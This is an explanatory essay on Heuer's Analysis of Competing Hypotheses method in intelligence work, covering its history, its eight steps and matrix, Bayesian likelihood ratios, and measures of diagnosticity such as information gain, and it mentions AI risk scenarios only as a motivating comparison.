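# Analysis of Competing Hypotheses: the method, its tests, and what they imply for comparing AI risk scenarios

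## Intelligence judgements and confirmation bias

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is an eight-step procedure for weighing rival explanations or forecasts against one body of evidence. Richards Heuer of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) devised it in the 1980s. The analyst lists the possible answers across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, rates every item against every answer, and favours the answer with the least evidence against it. Intelligence organisations in the United States and Britain teach ACH as a guard against confirmation bias, a family of tendencies to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. People who compare accounts of how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe face much the same problem as intelligence analysts, which is one reason to ask whether ACH works.

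### What an analyst has to judge

Governments ask their analysts what is happening, why it is happening and what will happen next. For example, they may ask whether a chemical plant is making fertiliser or nerve gas. Each possible answer is a hypothesis. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes the analyst's job as testing these alternatives against evidence. A set of hypotheses is exclusive and exhaustive when exactly one of them must be true. "Fertiliser" and "nerve gas" do not form such a set, because the plant could be making both or neither.

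Evidence seldom settles an intelligence question. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA manual of techniques for analysts, starts from the premise that information is incomplete and ambiguous and that adversaries conceal their intentions, their capabilities or both. A lack of reports about an attack plan may mean that there is no plan or that no informant was placed to hear of it. Armed groups and other non-state actors can also change faster than the agencies that watch them, so a good report may be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

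Opponents sometimes plant evidence for analysts to find. Heuer studied the case of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet KGB officer who defected to the United States in 1964. CIA officers at first thought he was a plant, part of a Soviet "master plot" to penetrate the agency, but the CIA later accepted him as a genuine defector. Heuer had once believed in the plot too, and in a classified 1987 paper he reviewed how people had tried to decide the question. Looking for a Soviet motive to deceive and for anomalies in Nosenko's story had led him towards the plot theory. He abandoned it after asking what the Soviets would have had to sacrifice for such a deception and testing the theory's predictions. Anomalies are hard to interpret because a liar and an honest man with a poor memory can both be expected to leave holes in their stories.

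### Base rates, likelihoods and Bayes' rule

Probability theory treats this problem exactly. For example, an analyst might want to know whether a factory hides a weapons programme. If one in ten comparable factories has turned out to hide one, then 10% is the base rate, or prior probability, which is how probable the hypothesis is before she considers the new evidence. A satellite picture then shows lorries arriving at night. She needs to know how probable that sight would be if the factory had a programme (say 90%) and if it had none (say 30%). Each of these two numbers is a likelihood, written P(E|H), the probability of the evidence E if the hypothesis H is true.

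Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the likelihoods. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of another:

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)]

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The analyst starts at odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3, or 3, so her new odds are 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. Counting factories gives the same answer. Among 100 such factories, 10 have a programme, and 9 of those receive lorries at night. Of the 90 without a programme, 27 also receive lorries at night. So 9 of the 36 factories that receive lorries at night have a programme, which is 25%.

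So the evidence has made the hypothesis much more probable, but the hypothesis is still probably false. People commonly miss this in two ways. Someone who answers "90%" has mistaken the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis for the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Someone who answers "75%" has used the likelihood ratio correctly but started from even odds, as if half of all factories hid weapons. Psychologists call the second mistake base-rate neglect.

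If a government with no weapons programme might send lorries at night to deceive observers, the sight of them is more probable without a programme than the analyst first thought. The picture is unchanged, and the lorries fit a weapons programme as well as before. But raising the likelihood of seeing them without a programme from 30% to 60% reduces the ratio to 1.5 and the probability of a programme to about 14%, not far above the base rate.

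Further evidence multiplies the odds in the same way. Suppose that an informant reports seeing chemical precursors inside, and that such a report is six times as probable with a programme as without. With the original figures for the lorries, the odds rise from 1:3 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. Multiplying this way is correct only if the two items are independent given the hypothesis. If the informant had heard about the lorries and invented the rest, the analyst would be counting one observation twice. Applying Bayes' rule as if all the items were independent in this sense is called naive Bayes, and whether it is a fair approximation depends on where the evidence came from.

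Analysts seldom have numbers like these, and they can also disagree over which past cases should supply the base rate for a one-off event. But the rule determines which questions need an answer, even a rough one, and analysts can use it to identify where a piece of biased reasoning goes wrong.

### What people mean by confirmation bias

In the literature on intelligence, the term "confirmation bias" refers to at least five different faults. Distinguishing them is useful because the results of an experiment on one may not apply to the others.

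An analyst may ignore alternative hypotheses. She may find that lorries arriving at night fit a weapons programme very well, and stop there. To work out the likelihood ratio, she also needs to know how often innocent factories receive lorries at night. Without the ratio, she cannot know whether the picture should change her belief at all.

The analyst may seek only supporting evidence, for instance by asking only for photographs of whatever a weapons programme would produce. This is not necessarily a fault, because looking for what a favoured hypothesis predicts is a fair test if the result could go either way and she counts a failed search against the hypothesis. The lorries, for example, were something the hypothesis predicted, and they might not have appeared. The search becomes biased when she looks only where she would find "support" whether or not the hypothesis is true, or dismisses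 searches that find nothing. In their own experiment, Dhami and colleagues also looked for a related fault, which is to name as future signs to watch for only developments that would confirm the hypothesis.

Confirmation bias can also take the form of reading new evidence in favour of a current belief. If three vague reports are each equally probable with or without a programme, they should leave the odds unchanged. But if an analyst who leans towards the programme reads each report as twice as probable with it, the three readings turn even odds into 8 to 1. Several experiments on ACH have tried to measure something like this by giving people evidence in stages, with early items that favour one hypothesis and later ones that do not. According to Dhami and colleagues, Lehner, Adelman, Cheikes and Brown measured it in 2008 by correlating people's confidence in an initial hypothesis with their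 ratings of how far later evidence supported it. This measure is sensible but imperfect. A report that contradicts a well-founded belief is more likely to be mistaken or planted, so some correlation is reasonable and only the excess is bias.

An analyst may list every hypothesis and rate every item of evidence fairly, but still err at the final step by choosing the hypothesis with the most items in its favour and ignoring the items against it. Bayes' rule uses both kinds of item, multiplying their likelihoods together.

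Last, an analyst may fail to revise her judgement when the evidence for it is discredited. If the informant in the example admits that he made up his report, the odds should fall from 2 to 1 back to 1 to 3. She makes this error if she drops the informant from her file but still thinks that the factory probably hides a programme.

A procedure can help with some of these faults and leave others alone. A table with a column for each hypothesis makes it hard to forget that there are alternatives. But the analyst still supplies every rating, and if she reads new evidence in favour of her current belief, she can do so in each cell of the table. Base-rate neglect is a separate fault, which even a person with no favourite hypothesis can commit. An analyst can also avoid all five faults and still be inaccurate, meaning that her judgement is far from the right answer or the right probability, because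 she has estimated the likelihoods badly.

### Heuer's diagnosis

Heuer joined the CIA in 1951 from graduate school at Berkeley and spent 24 years in its Directorate of Operations, which runs spies, before moving to the analytic side in 1975. He came to cognitive psychology through the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which he began reading after an academic convention in 1977. He retired in 1979 as head of the methodology unit in the office of political analysis and continued as a contractor until 1995. ACH began as the core of a 1984 interagency course on Soviet deception, so it was first used against planted evidence.

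*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), the book that made the method known, collects articles that Heuer wrote for colleagues between 1978 and 1986. He chose the psychological experiments that seemed most relevant to analysts and described them in plain language, and he warned that psychologists and decision analysts might complain of oversimplification.

In the book's eighth chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer criticizes analysts for settling for the first satisfactory answer. They start with the answer they suspect is right and check whether the evidence supports it. They stop if it does; otherwise, they explain the evidence away or try the next answer the same way. Decision theorists call this satisficing, taking the first option that is good enough instead of comparing all of them. It fails in intelligence work because most evidence fits several hypotheses,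 and an analyst who stops at the first good fit never learns that another would have fitted just as well.

Douglas MacEachin, a former head of the CIA's analytic directorate, argued in the foreword to Heuer's book that people too often interpret new information through an existing model when they should use it to question the model's premises. He thought that hiring more experts, the usual remedy after a failure, offers no protection because experts fall into the same traps with more confidence. Jack Davis, another CIA veteran, recalled in the introduction that MacEachin had read through the directorate's published papers in the 1990s. MacEachin found that about a third of those meant to assist policymakers had no discernible argument for their judgements, and another third had a flawed one.

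MacEachin's tally suggests instead that many analysts simply argued badly. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article on the CIA's site, argues that Heuer and Randolph Pherson, his co-author on a later textbook, trace failures to emotion and psychological bias and leave out errors of logic. This criticism goes too far when applied to Heuer's book, which has a whole chapter on mistakes in estimating probabilities. It is a stronger objection to the diagnosis behind ACH, because satisficing does not explain base-rate neglect. An analyst can patiently compare all her hypotheses and still leave out the base rates.

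### From optional aid to official training

For years, analysts could choose whether to use ACH. Davis wrote in 1999 that Heuer was much less well known inside the CIA than the managers who had set its standards, and had never had their power to impose anything. This changed because of the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken judgement, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Confirmation bias became a popular explanation of the Iraq error, and official reviews on both sides of the Atlantic led to reforms intended partly to reduce bias among analysts.

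US Congress' *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004) set requirements for intelligence analysis but left open how analysts were to meet them. Section 1017 requires the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", but only "as appropriate". It describes this as "red-team analysis", in which people set out to challenge a prevailing conclusion. Section 1019 requires the Director to make someone responsible for seeing that finished reports follow "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft", and provides for regular reviews of whether they express uncertainty properly and separate evidence from assumption. Section 1020 gives analysts a person to turn to about problems of tradecraft or political pressure. None of the three sections mentions ACH or structured analytic techniques, the written step-by-step procedures of which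 ACH is one, although researchers who write about ACH sometimes claim that the Act "mandated" such techniques. A 2022 provision, which appears as a note in the U.S. Code's *Collection, Analysis, and Sharing of Intelligence*, calls for a policy on annual training in analytic standards.

Analysts learned the techniques from manuals and courses. By March 2008 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had built its foundation courses for analysts on them, according to *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), which the DIA issued as a companion to the CIA manual of the same name. The 2009 edition of the CIA manual includes ACH among a small number of techniques and describes it as "a highly effective technique when there is a large amount of data", but cites no evidence for this. Ten years earlier, Heuer had called ACH "a surprisingly effective, proven process" in the opening lines of *Analysis of Competing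 Hypotheses*. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence gave the method a prominent place in its 2013 handbook, *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*, as a way to consider all the evidence in the light of all the hypotheses "as objectively as possible". A few small experiments had appeared by then, and the evidence since has not supported the manuals' confidence. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) found little or no overall benefit to judgement.

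## The eight steps and the matrix

Heuer's remedy for satisficing is to lay the problem out in a table. Before introducing ACH, he has readers practise by deciding which of three cars to buy. The buyer lists the attributes that matter to her, such as price and styling, and divides 100 percent among them according to their importance. For each attribute, she divides ten points among the cars. She then multiplies the points by the percentages and adds up the results for each car. Finally, she changes the percentages to see whether a husband who cares more about styling would end up with a different car. Heuer recommends writing all this down because people cannot keep every feature of every car in mind at once, so they think of one car, then another, and vacillate.

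In an ACH matrix, hypotheses replace the cars and evidence replaces the attributes. The analyst looks first at the evidence against each hypothesis, whereas the car buyer adds up everything in a car's favour.

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer illustrates the procedure with the question of whether Iraq would retaliate for a US missile strike. On 26 June 1993, the United States fired 23 Tomahawk missiles at the headquarters of the Iraqi Intelligence Service in Baghdad in response to an alleged Iraqi plot to kill former President George H. W. Bush. The question was real, but Heuer invented the evidence and the ratings, and they do not reflect what US intelligence knew or believed at the time.

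### Step 1: listing the hypotheses

The analyst begins by identifying the possible answers, or hypotheses, preferably with a group of colleagues with different backgrounds. An analyst who never thinks of the right answer cannot choose it, and Heuer cites psychological research which found that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. Heuer therefore wants the group to list every possibility, however remote, before anyone judges which ones are plausible.

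The Iraq example has three hypotheses:

- H1: Iraq will not retaliate.
- H2: Iraq will back a few minor terrorist attacks.
- H3: Iraq is preparing a major terrorist attack, possibly on CIA installations.

*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes ACH as starting from an exclusive and exhaustive set of hypotheses. Heuer's three hypotheses do not quite form such a set. Iraq could sponsor minor attacks while planning a major one, so H2 and H3 could both be true. If Iraq had instead fired on American aircraft patrolling Iraqi airspace, none of the three would have been true.

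Heuer doesn't set a fixed number of hypotheses. He advises considering more when the uncertainty is greater or more depends on the answer, and grouping some together if there are more than seven.

At some point the analyst has to drop the hypotheses that are not worth her time. Heuer warns her not to confuse an unproven hypothesis, for which there is no evidence, with a disproved one, against which there is positive evidence. If nobody has reported a plot against a CIA installation, H3 is merely unproven. An analyst who drops it at this stage will not look for evidence that might support it, and her decision will then seem justified because no such evidence turns up.

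Deception is Heuer's main example of a hypothesis that analysts reject too early. They see no sign that an opponent is deceiving them and conclude that he is not. But a competent deceiver leaves few signs, so analysts should expect to see few whether or not he is deceiving them. Heuer wants deception to stay on the list until the analyst has disproved it, or at least searched for it systematically and found nothing.

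Heuer applies this to India's nuclear tests of 1998, which took the United States by surprise. According to Admiral Jeremiah, whom he cites, the intelligence agencies had reported "no indication" that India would test in the near term. Heuer argues that analysts using ACH would certainly have listed the hypothesis that India was preparing a test and hiding the preparations. They would then have had to consider India's motive and means for hiding them, and whether American intelligence could have seen through the concealment. His argument is plausible, but he wrote it after the tests, when he knew which hypothesis had been missing.

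His more general advice does not depend on hindsight. Before writing that there is no evidence of something, an analyst should ask whether she could expect to see evidence if it were true. Suppose India could hide its preparations nine times out of ten. Then the probability of seeing nothing is 0.9 if a test is coming and 1 if it is not, so seeing nothing hardly changes the odds.

By the same reasoning, an absence of evidence does not support the deception hypothesis. An analyst who keeps deception on the list has no reason yet to think it probable. A hypothesis that predicts an absence of evidence is also very hard to disprove, a danger Heuer knew from the Nosenko case.

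### Step 2: listing the evidence

Next, the analyst lists the significant evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Heuer uses "evidence" broadly, to include the analyst's own assumptions about what a government wants and how it usually behaves, because these assumptions often determine the conclusion. An analyst who leaves them off the list may mistake a preconception for a conclusion drawn from reports.

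She first writes down the evidence that bears on all the hypotheses and then takes the hypotheses one at a time. For each, she asks what she should expect to see, and not to see, if it were true. If she does not see something that she expected, there are several possible reasons:

- it has not happened
- it is not normally observable
- someone is concealing it
- nobody has looked for it

These reasons have very different implications. If Iraq were planning a major attack, its agents might be watching American buildings. A lack of reports of such surveillance counts against H3 if American officers have been looking for it and would probably have noticed it, but it is almost no evidence if nobody has looked.

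These questions are meant to stop analysts from attending only to what someone has reported. Heuer recalls the Sherlock Holmes story in which the vital clue is that a dog did not bark in the night. Likewise, when analysts judge whether an army is about to attack, the preparations it has not made may be more informative than those it has.

### Steps 3 and 4: filling in and refining the matrix

In step 3 the analyst draws up the matrix and marks each item as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis. Heuer lets the analyst choose the notation. His own matrix uses a plus for consistent, a minus for inconsistent and a double minus for strongly inconsistent.

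| Evidence (invented by Heuer) | H1: no retaliation | H2: minor terrorist actions | H3: major terrorist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: Saddam Hussein says publicly that he will not retaliate | + | + | + |
| E2: Iraq mounted no terrorist offensive during the 1991 Gulf War | + | + | − |
| E3: assumption that Iraq does not want to provoke another war with the US | + | + | − |
| E4: Iraq's radio broadcasts to its agents become longer or more frequent | − | + | + |
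| E5: Iraq tells its embassies to take extra security precautions | − | + | + |
| E6: assumption that Saddam would suffer an unacceptable loss of face by not retaliating | −− | + | + |

The analyst fills in the matrix row by row, comparing one item of evidence with every hypothesis before she goes on to the next item. Heuer considers this perhaps the most important part of the procedure, and the part that analysts are most likely to overlook or misunderstand, because they naturally take one hypothesis at a time and look at how well the evidence fits it. An analyst who did this with H3 would find four items that fit a major attack, but she might not notice that all four fit minor attacks equally well.

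The analyst works across each row to see how well an item of evidence separates the hypotheses. Heuer calls this the item's diagnosticity, and probability theory can express it as a likelihood ratio. He compares undiagnostic evidence to a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but of little help in deciding which illness she has.

E1 is consistent with all three hypotheses, so it doesn't help an analyst choose between them. Saddam might promise not to retaliate and then do so, or threaten to retaliate and then do nothing, so Heuer gives no credence to his public statements. An analyst who listed this one as support for H1 would be mistaken.

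E4 does help to decide whether Iraq will retaliate, because Iraq is more likely to increase its broadcasts to its agents if it is planning to retaliate than if it is not. But E4 doesn't help to choose between H2 and H3, because the broadcasts fit a minor attack as well as a major one. The analyst has to rely on E2 and E3 for that choice.

E6 has the only double minus, the strongest mark in the matrix. If Saddam could not bear the humiliation of doing nothing, then H1 is very unlikely, which leaves H2 and H3. Heuer calls E6 a "linchpin assumption" because the conclusion depends on it. Nobody has observed E6. It comes from the analyst's own idea of Saddam's character, the sort of assumption that step 2 makes explicit.

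Heuer mentions that an analyst could replace the mark in each cell with a number, the likelihood that Bayes' rule requires. He presents this as an occasional refinement and does not explain how to combine the numbers. He also suggests that she could note in each cell how important the item is and how easily someone could have faked or concealed it.

In step 4, the analyst revises the matrix. She reconsiders the wording of the hypotheses, adds any that are missing and considers merging any two that little or no evidence separates. Without E2 and E3, for example, H2 and H3 would have identical columns, and she might merge them into the hypothesis that Iraq will retaliate in some way. She also adds any unlisted evidence or assumptions that are influencing her thinking. Then she moves items that don't help distinguish between the hypotheses, such as E1, to a separate list as a record. This keeps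 a long list of facts from making her more confident without giving her any reason to prefer one answer to another.

### Steps 5 and 6: drawing a conclusion and testing it

The analyst doesn't work down the columns until step 5, when she compares each hypothesis in turn with all the evidence and tries to disprove it rather than prove it. Under Heuer's rule, the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely, and the one with the most is probably the least likely. If the double minus counts as two, H1 has four minuses, H3 has two and H2 has none. The tentative conclusion is therefore H2, that Iraq will sponsor some minor terrorist actions.

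Heuer bases the rule on a principle he takes from the scientific method. Evidence that fits a hypothesis cannot prove it, because the same evidence may also fit others, whereas a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject it. He therefore treats the pluses as "far less significant", since one can write a long list of facts consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. People tend to give more weight to information that supports their beliefs than to information that weakens them, and Heuer tells them to do the reverse. The main theoretical dispute about ACH is whether it is right to discount supporting evidence in this way.

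Heuer calls the count a "rough ranking", because some items are more important than others and a minus does not show how inconsistent an item is. He tells analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." If an analyst disagrees with the result, Heuer thinks she must have left out something that influences her and should go back and add it.

This advice makes the matrix a more accurate record of the analyst's thinking but weakens it as a check on her judgment. An analyst who was convinced from the start that Iraq would do nothing could keep adding considerations until H1 appeared most likely, while still following Heuer's instructions. The remaining protection is that a colleague could see what she had added.

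In step 6 the analyst asks what would happen to her conclusion if a few critical items of evidence were wrong, misleading or open to another interpretation. Heuer believes that analysts often go wrong because nobody challenged a key assumption. He points out that "question your assumptions" is useless advice unless analysts know which assumptions to question, and the matrix helps them find the few that matter.

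Suppose the analyst working on the Iraq matrix decides that Saddam could tolerate the loss of face, and deletes E6. H1 then has two minuses, the same number as H3, and H2 still leads. E4 and E5 may also have innocent explanations. An intelligence service that has just lost its headquarters may need to send its agents new instructions, and Iraq might well tell its embassies to take precautions because it feared another American attack, whether or not it planned one of its own. If she accepts both explanations, H1 has no minuses left and is level with H2. So the conclusion that Iraq will retaliate depends on one assumption about Saddam's pride and two observations that may have nothing to do with retaliation.

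Heuer also recommends reconsidering the possibility of deception at this point. The analyst asks whether the other side knows about her sources and could have manipulated them. She considers a foreign deception planner's motive, opportunity and means from his point of view, along with what he would gain and lose. For example, if Iraq knew that the Americans were monitoring its broadcasts, it could have transmitted more to frighten them. Where the analyst has relied on someone else's interpretation of a source, such doubts may lead her back to the original material.

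### Steps 7 and 8: reporting and watching for change

In step 7, the analyst should report how likely all the hypotheses are and explain why she rejected the ones she did. A policymaker who reads only that Iraq will probably sponsor minor attacks may make no plans for a major one. Heuer wants analysts to be more specific than "probably true", which he notes could mean anything from a 55 to an 85 percent chance. A decision based on that judgement would therefore have a 15 to 45 percent chance of resting on a mistake.

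Heuer knew that analysts would resist discussing alternative hypotheses in their reports. They usually present their judgements in narrative essays, which are poorly suited to comparing alternatives. Many feel that discussing the alternatives makes a report longer and less persuasive, and some fear that the reader will seize on one of the rejected ideas.

In step 8, the analyst names in advance the developments that would change her mind. In the Iraq example, she might write that reports of Iraqi agents watching an American installation would make her take H3 more seriously. If such a report then arrives, she will find it harder to explain away because she has already said what it would mean.

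Heuer did not expect analysts to go through all eight steps every time. With practice, they could absorb the basic ideas into their ordinary thinking and keep the full procedure for highly controversial issues. On those issues, two analysts who disagree can also compare their matrices to find the cells where they differ. Heuer also reported that people who use ACH commonly become less confident in their favourite hypothesis and give the alternatives more credit. He thought this was often appropriate when information is poor. However, a loss of confidence is an improvement only if the analyst was overconfident before.

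### From marks to scores

Counting minuses makes sense only if everyone uses a minus to mean the same thing. In *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis*, Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues (2005) filled in a matrix for an imaginary terrorist threat to oil facilities in Iran. One of their five hypotheses, that the terrorists will not attack, has a minus for all seven items of evidence, including the amount of oil that the refinery at Abadan can produce. The refinery's capacity is not evidence against that hypothesis, and Heuer would presumably have marked it as irrelevant. Valtorta and colleagues seem to have used a minus for anything that does not support a hypothesis. If so, a hypothesis that nothing will happen gets a minus for every fact that is irrelevant to it.

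Software made the notation more uniform. The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a technology laboratory in California, developed a program for ACH with Heuer. The user selects each rating from a five-point list: very inconsistent, inconsistent, neutral or not applicable, consistent, and very consistent. She also rates the credibility and relevance of each item of evidence as high, medium or low. The program converts the ratings into numbers and adds them up to give each hypothesis an inconsistency score.

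Karvetski and Mandel reproduced this scoring for an experiment. A "very inconsistent" rating adds the following number of points against a hypothesis:

| Credibility of the evidence | High relevance | Medium relevance | Low relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Medium | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Low | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

An "inconsistent" rating adds half as much. The other three ratings all add zero, so it makes no difference to the score whether an item is very consistent with a hypothesis or has nothing to do with it. The hypothesis with the lowest total is supposed to be the most probable. (The program writes the points as negative numbers, in which case the best hypothesis is the one closest to zero.)

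One case in the experiment concerned a graffiti suspect who was either a gang member or a street artist. In the worked example, a background check suggests he is probably a street artist. The user rates this item medium for both credibility and relevance and marks it very inconsistent with "gang member", which adds 2 points against that hypothesis. An informant of unknown reliability also calls him a street artist. The user rates this item low on both and marks it only inconsistent with "gang member", which adds 0.5. A completely reliable informant says he is a gang member. The user rates this item high on both and marks it very inconsistent with "street artist", which adds 4 points against that hypothesis. The totals are 2.5 against "gang member" and 4 against "street artist", so the method favours "gang member".

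The same scale works for the Iraq matrix if a minus is read as "inconsistent" and a double minus as "very inconsistent". If every item is high in both credibility and relevance, H1 scores 8, H3 scores 4 and H2 scores 0. If the analyst doubts the evidence against H1, she might rate E4 and E5 low on both counts and give E6 low credibility and medium relevance. H1 then falls to 2.5, which ranks it ahead of H3. H2 stays at 0 whatever weights she chooses, because the weights apply only to inconsistent evidence and H2 has none. Heuer had suggested noting how important an item is and how easily it could be faked, to aid the analyst's judgement. The software converts similar notes into numbers and adds them up, using a fixed table to determine how much a doubt about a source changes the score.

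The variant in the British handbook, *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*, adds up likelihood scores instead of inconsistencies. It has the same name but is a different method, because evidence that fits a hypothesis counts in its favour. Suppose an analyst scores three items of evidence from 0 to 10 for how likely they would be under each of two hypotheses. The first hypothesis gets 9, 9 and 2, and the second gets 5, 5 and 5. Adding the scores favours the first hypothesis by 20 to 15. But if she treats the 2 as an inconsistency and the 5s as neutral, Heuer's rule favours the second, which has no inconsistencies. Two analysts could agree about every item of evidence, both say they had used ACH, and reach opposite conclusions.

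## Which evidence separates the hypotheses

Heuer's rule and the British handbook's both require the analyst to notice which items of evidence distinguish the hypotheses. The fever in Heuer's medical example does not distinguish one illness from another.

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls evidence diagnostic when it influences the analyst's judgement of the relative likelihood of the hypotheses. But a biased analyst may be influenced by evidence that shouldn't change her judgement. Probability theory has a definition that doesn't depend on the analyst.

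### The likelihood ratio

For two hypotheses, the measure of an item's diagnosticity is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule:

P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)

Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009) explain in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited* that a ratio above 1 supports H₁ and a ratio below 1 supports H₂. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the item has no diagnostic value for that pair. The further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more diagnostic the item is. A ratio of 1/4 supports H₂ as strongly as a ratio of 4 supports H₁.

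Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people with flu have a fever, as do 90% of people with malaria and 1% of healthy people. The fever then has a ratio of 90 to 1 for flu against good health, but 1 to 1 for flu against malaria. If a doctor defends her suspicion of flu by noting that the patient has a fever and that nearly everyone with flu has one, she is using only the top half of the ratio and could make the same argument for malaria.

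An item of evidence can even count against a hypothesis that predicts it. If a symptom occurs in 70% of flu patients and 95% of malaria patients, a doctor deciding between the two who finds it should think malaria a little more likely than before and flu a little less likely, even though most flu patients have the symptom. Conversely, a rash that appears in 2% of malaria patients and 0.1% of flu patients is strong evidence for malaria, because it is 20 times as common in malaria patients. A doctor who asked only whether malaria usually causes the rash would dismiss this evidence.

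### Information gain and probability gain

With three hypotheses, each item of evidence has three likelihood ratios, one for each pair. An analyst deciding what to look for next doesn't yet know what she will find. Psychologists who study how people choose questions handle this uncertainty with measures that average over the possible answers. *Finding useful questions* (Nelson, 2005) compares several of these measures, including information gain and probability gain.

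Suppose a chemical plant makes exactly one of three products. Of every 100 such plants, 50 make fertiliser, 30 make pesticide and 20 make nerve gas. The analyst can ask one of three questions, and the table gives the (invented) chance of a yes answer to each, by kind of plant.

| Question | Fertiliser | Pesticide | Nerve gas | Information gain | Probability gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it take deliveries of phosphorus compounds? | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
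| Do neighbours complain of a smell? | 30% | 70% | 30% | 0.10 bits | 6 points |
| Do farmers confirm buying its fertiliser? | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0.17 bits | 0 |

Probability gain is the expected rise in the chance of picking the right hypothesis:

probability gain = Σ P(answer) × (highest P(H|answer)) − (highest P(H))

If the analyst asks nothing, she should guess fertiliser, and she will be right for 50 plants in 100. Suppose she asks whether neighbours complain about the smell. They complain about 42 of the plants, of which 15 make fertiliser, 21 pesticide and 6 nerve gas, so she guesses pesticide and is right 21 times. They don't complain about the other 58, of which 35 make fertiliser, so she guesses fertiliser and is right 35 times. Her total is 56 correct guesses, a gain of 6 percentage points.

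Information gain is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

entropy = Σ P(H) × log₂(1/P(H))

Entropy is zero when the analyst is certain and 1 bit when she faces two equally probable hypotheses. She starts with 1.49 bits. Asking about the smell lowers this to 1.39 bits on average, an information gain of 0.10 bits.

The question about farmers does better on information gain and worse on probability gain. Farmers confirm buying fertiliser from 15 of the 100 plants. For the other 85, fertiliser is still the best guess, with 35 plants against 30 and 20 for the other two hypotheses. The analyst guesses fertiliser whatever the answer, so asking the question cannot make her guesses more accurate. But it reduces her average uncertainty to 1.32 bits, because she becomes certain about the 15 confirmed plants.

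The measures can disagree even when there are only two hypotheses. Nelson searched by computer for strong disagreements and found a pair of questions that shows one. The first question had an information gain of 0.28 bits but no probability gain, meaning that asking it did not improve the chance of a correct guess. The second had an information gain of only 0.16 bits but improved that chance by about 10 percentage points.

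The better measure depends on what the analyst will do with the answer. Probability gain suits someone who can ask one question, must then choose, and loses equally from every mistake. Baron, Beattie and Hershey used it as the standard in medical experiments published in 1988, and judged people biased for giving positive ratings to tests that could not change the diagnosis. Nelson found that much of this "information bias" disappears if information gain is the standard. A doctor who can order a second test may well want the first one even if it would not change her diagnosis on its own. Neither measure weights mistakes by their severity, although missing a nerve gas plant is worse than confusing fertiliser with pesticide.

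Likelihood ratios are the right measure of how much an observation tells the analyst once she has made it, but they are a poor guide to which observation she should try to make. Nelson argues against choosing a question by averaging the likelihood ratios of its possible answers, with each ratio taken in whichever direction makes it larger. The evidence comes from about 500 people walking across a university campus in San Diego, 51% of whom were men. No man in the sample wore a skirt and no woman had a beard, so seeing either one identified the person's sex with certainty and had an infinite likelihood ratio. The average for each of those two questions was therefore infinite too, however rarely anyone saw a skirt or a beard. But asking about a skirt allowed a correct guess only 52% of the time, and asking about a beard 59%. Asking about hair length, which was never conclusive, allowed a correct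 guess 93% of the time.

Robinson (2021) warns in *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* that measures which reward a fall in entropy encourage analysts to become more certain of the leading hypothesis. He prefers to value information by whether it changes the conclusion. His warning applies best to evidence the analyst already has. For example, if she learns that farmers have bought nothing from the plant, her entropy rises from 1.49 to 1.55 bits because her leading hypothesis has become less likely. If she valued evidence by how much it reduced entropy, she would give this answer a negative value, although it was worth knowing. She can avoid this mistake by calculating information gain before she knows the answer and including every possible answer.

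### What "consistent" can mean

Most analysts who use ACH don't calculate any of this. They mark each item of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis and look for rows in which the marks differ. This works only if "consistent" has a definite meaning. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, object that ACH never defines the term. An analyst could take it to mean how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, or that the two seem to go together.

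Suppose that the chemical plant has armed guards. So do 70% of fertiliser plants (whose products thieves could turn into explosives), 40% of pesticide plants and 90% of nerve gas plants. An analyst who marks anything above 50% as consistent (C) and anything below as inconsistent (I) could fill in the row in four ways:

| What the analyst asks | Fertiliser | Pesticide | Nerve gas |
|---|---|---|---|
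| P(E\|H): how probable are guards at this kind of plant? | C (70%) | I (40%) | C (90%) |
| P(H\|E): how probable is this kind of plant, given the guards? | C (54%) | I (18%) | I (28%) |
| Compatibility: could this kind of plant have guards? | C | C | C |
| Resemblance: do guards fit her picture of this kind of plant? | I | I | C |

Bayes' rule requires P(E|H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Heuer's optional numbers and the British handbook's scores also represent this probability. Even when an analyst judges consistency by it, the marks C (consistent) and I (inconsistent) don't show how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over another. The presence of guards favours nerve gas over fertiliser by 9 to 7, but both hypotheses get a C. The rash in the medical example would get an I under both flu and malaria, although it favours malaria by 20 to 1.

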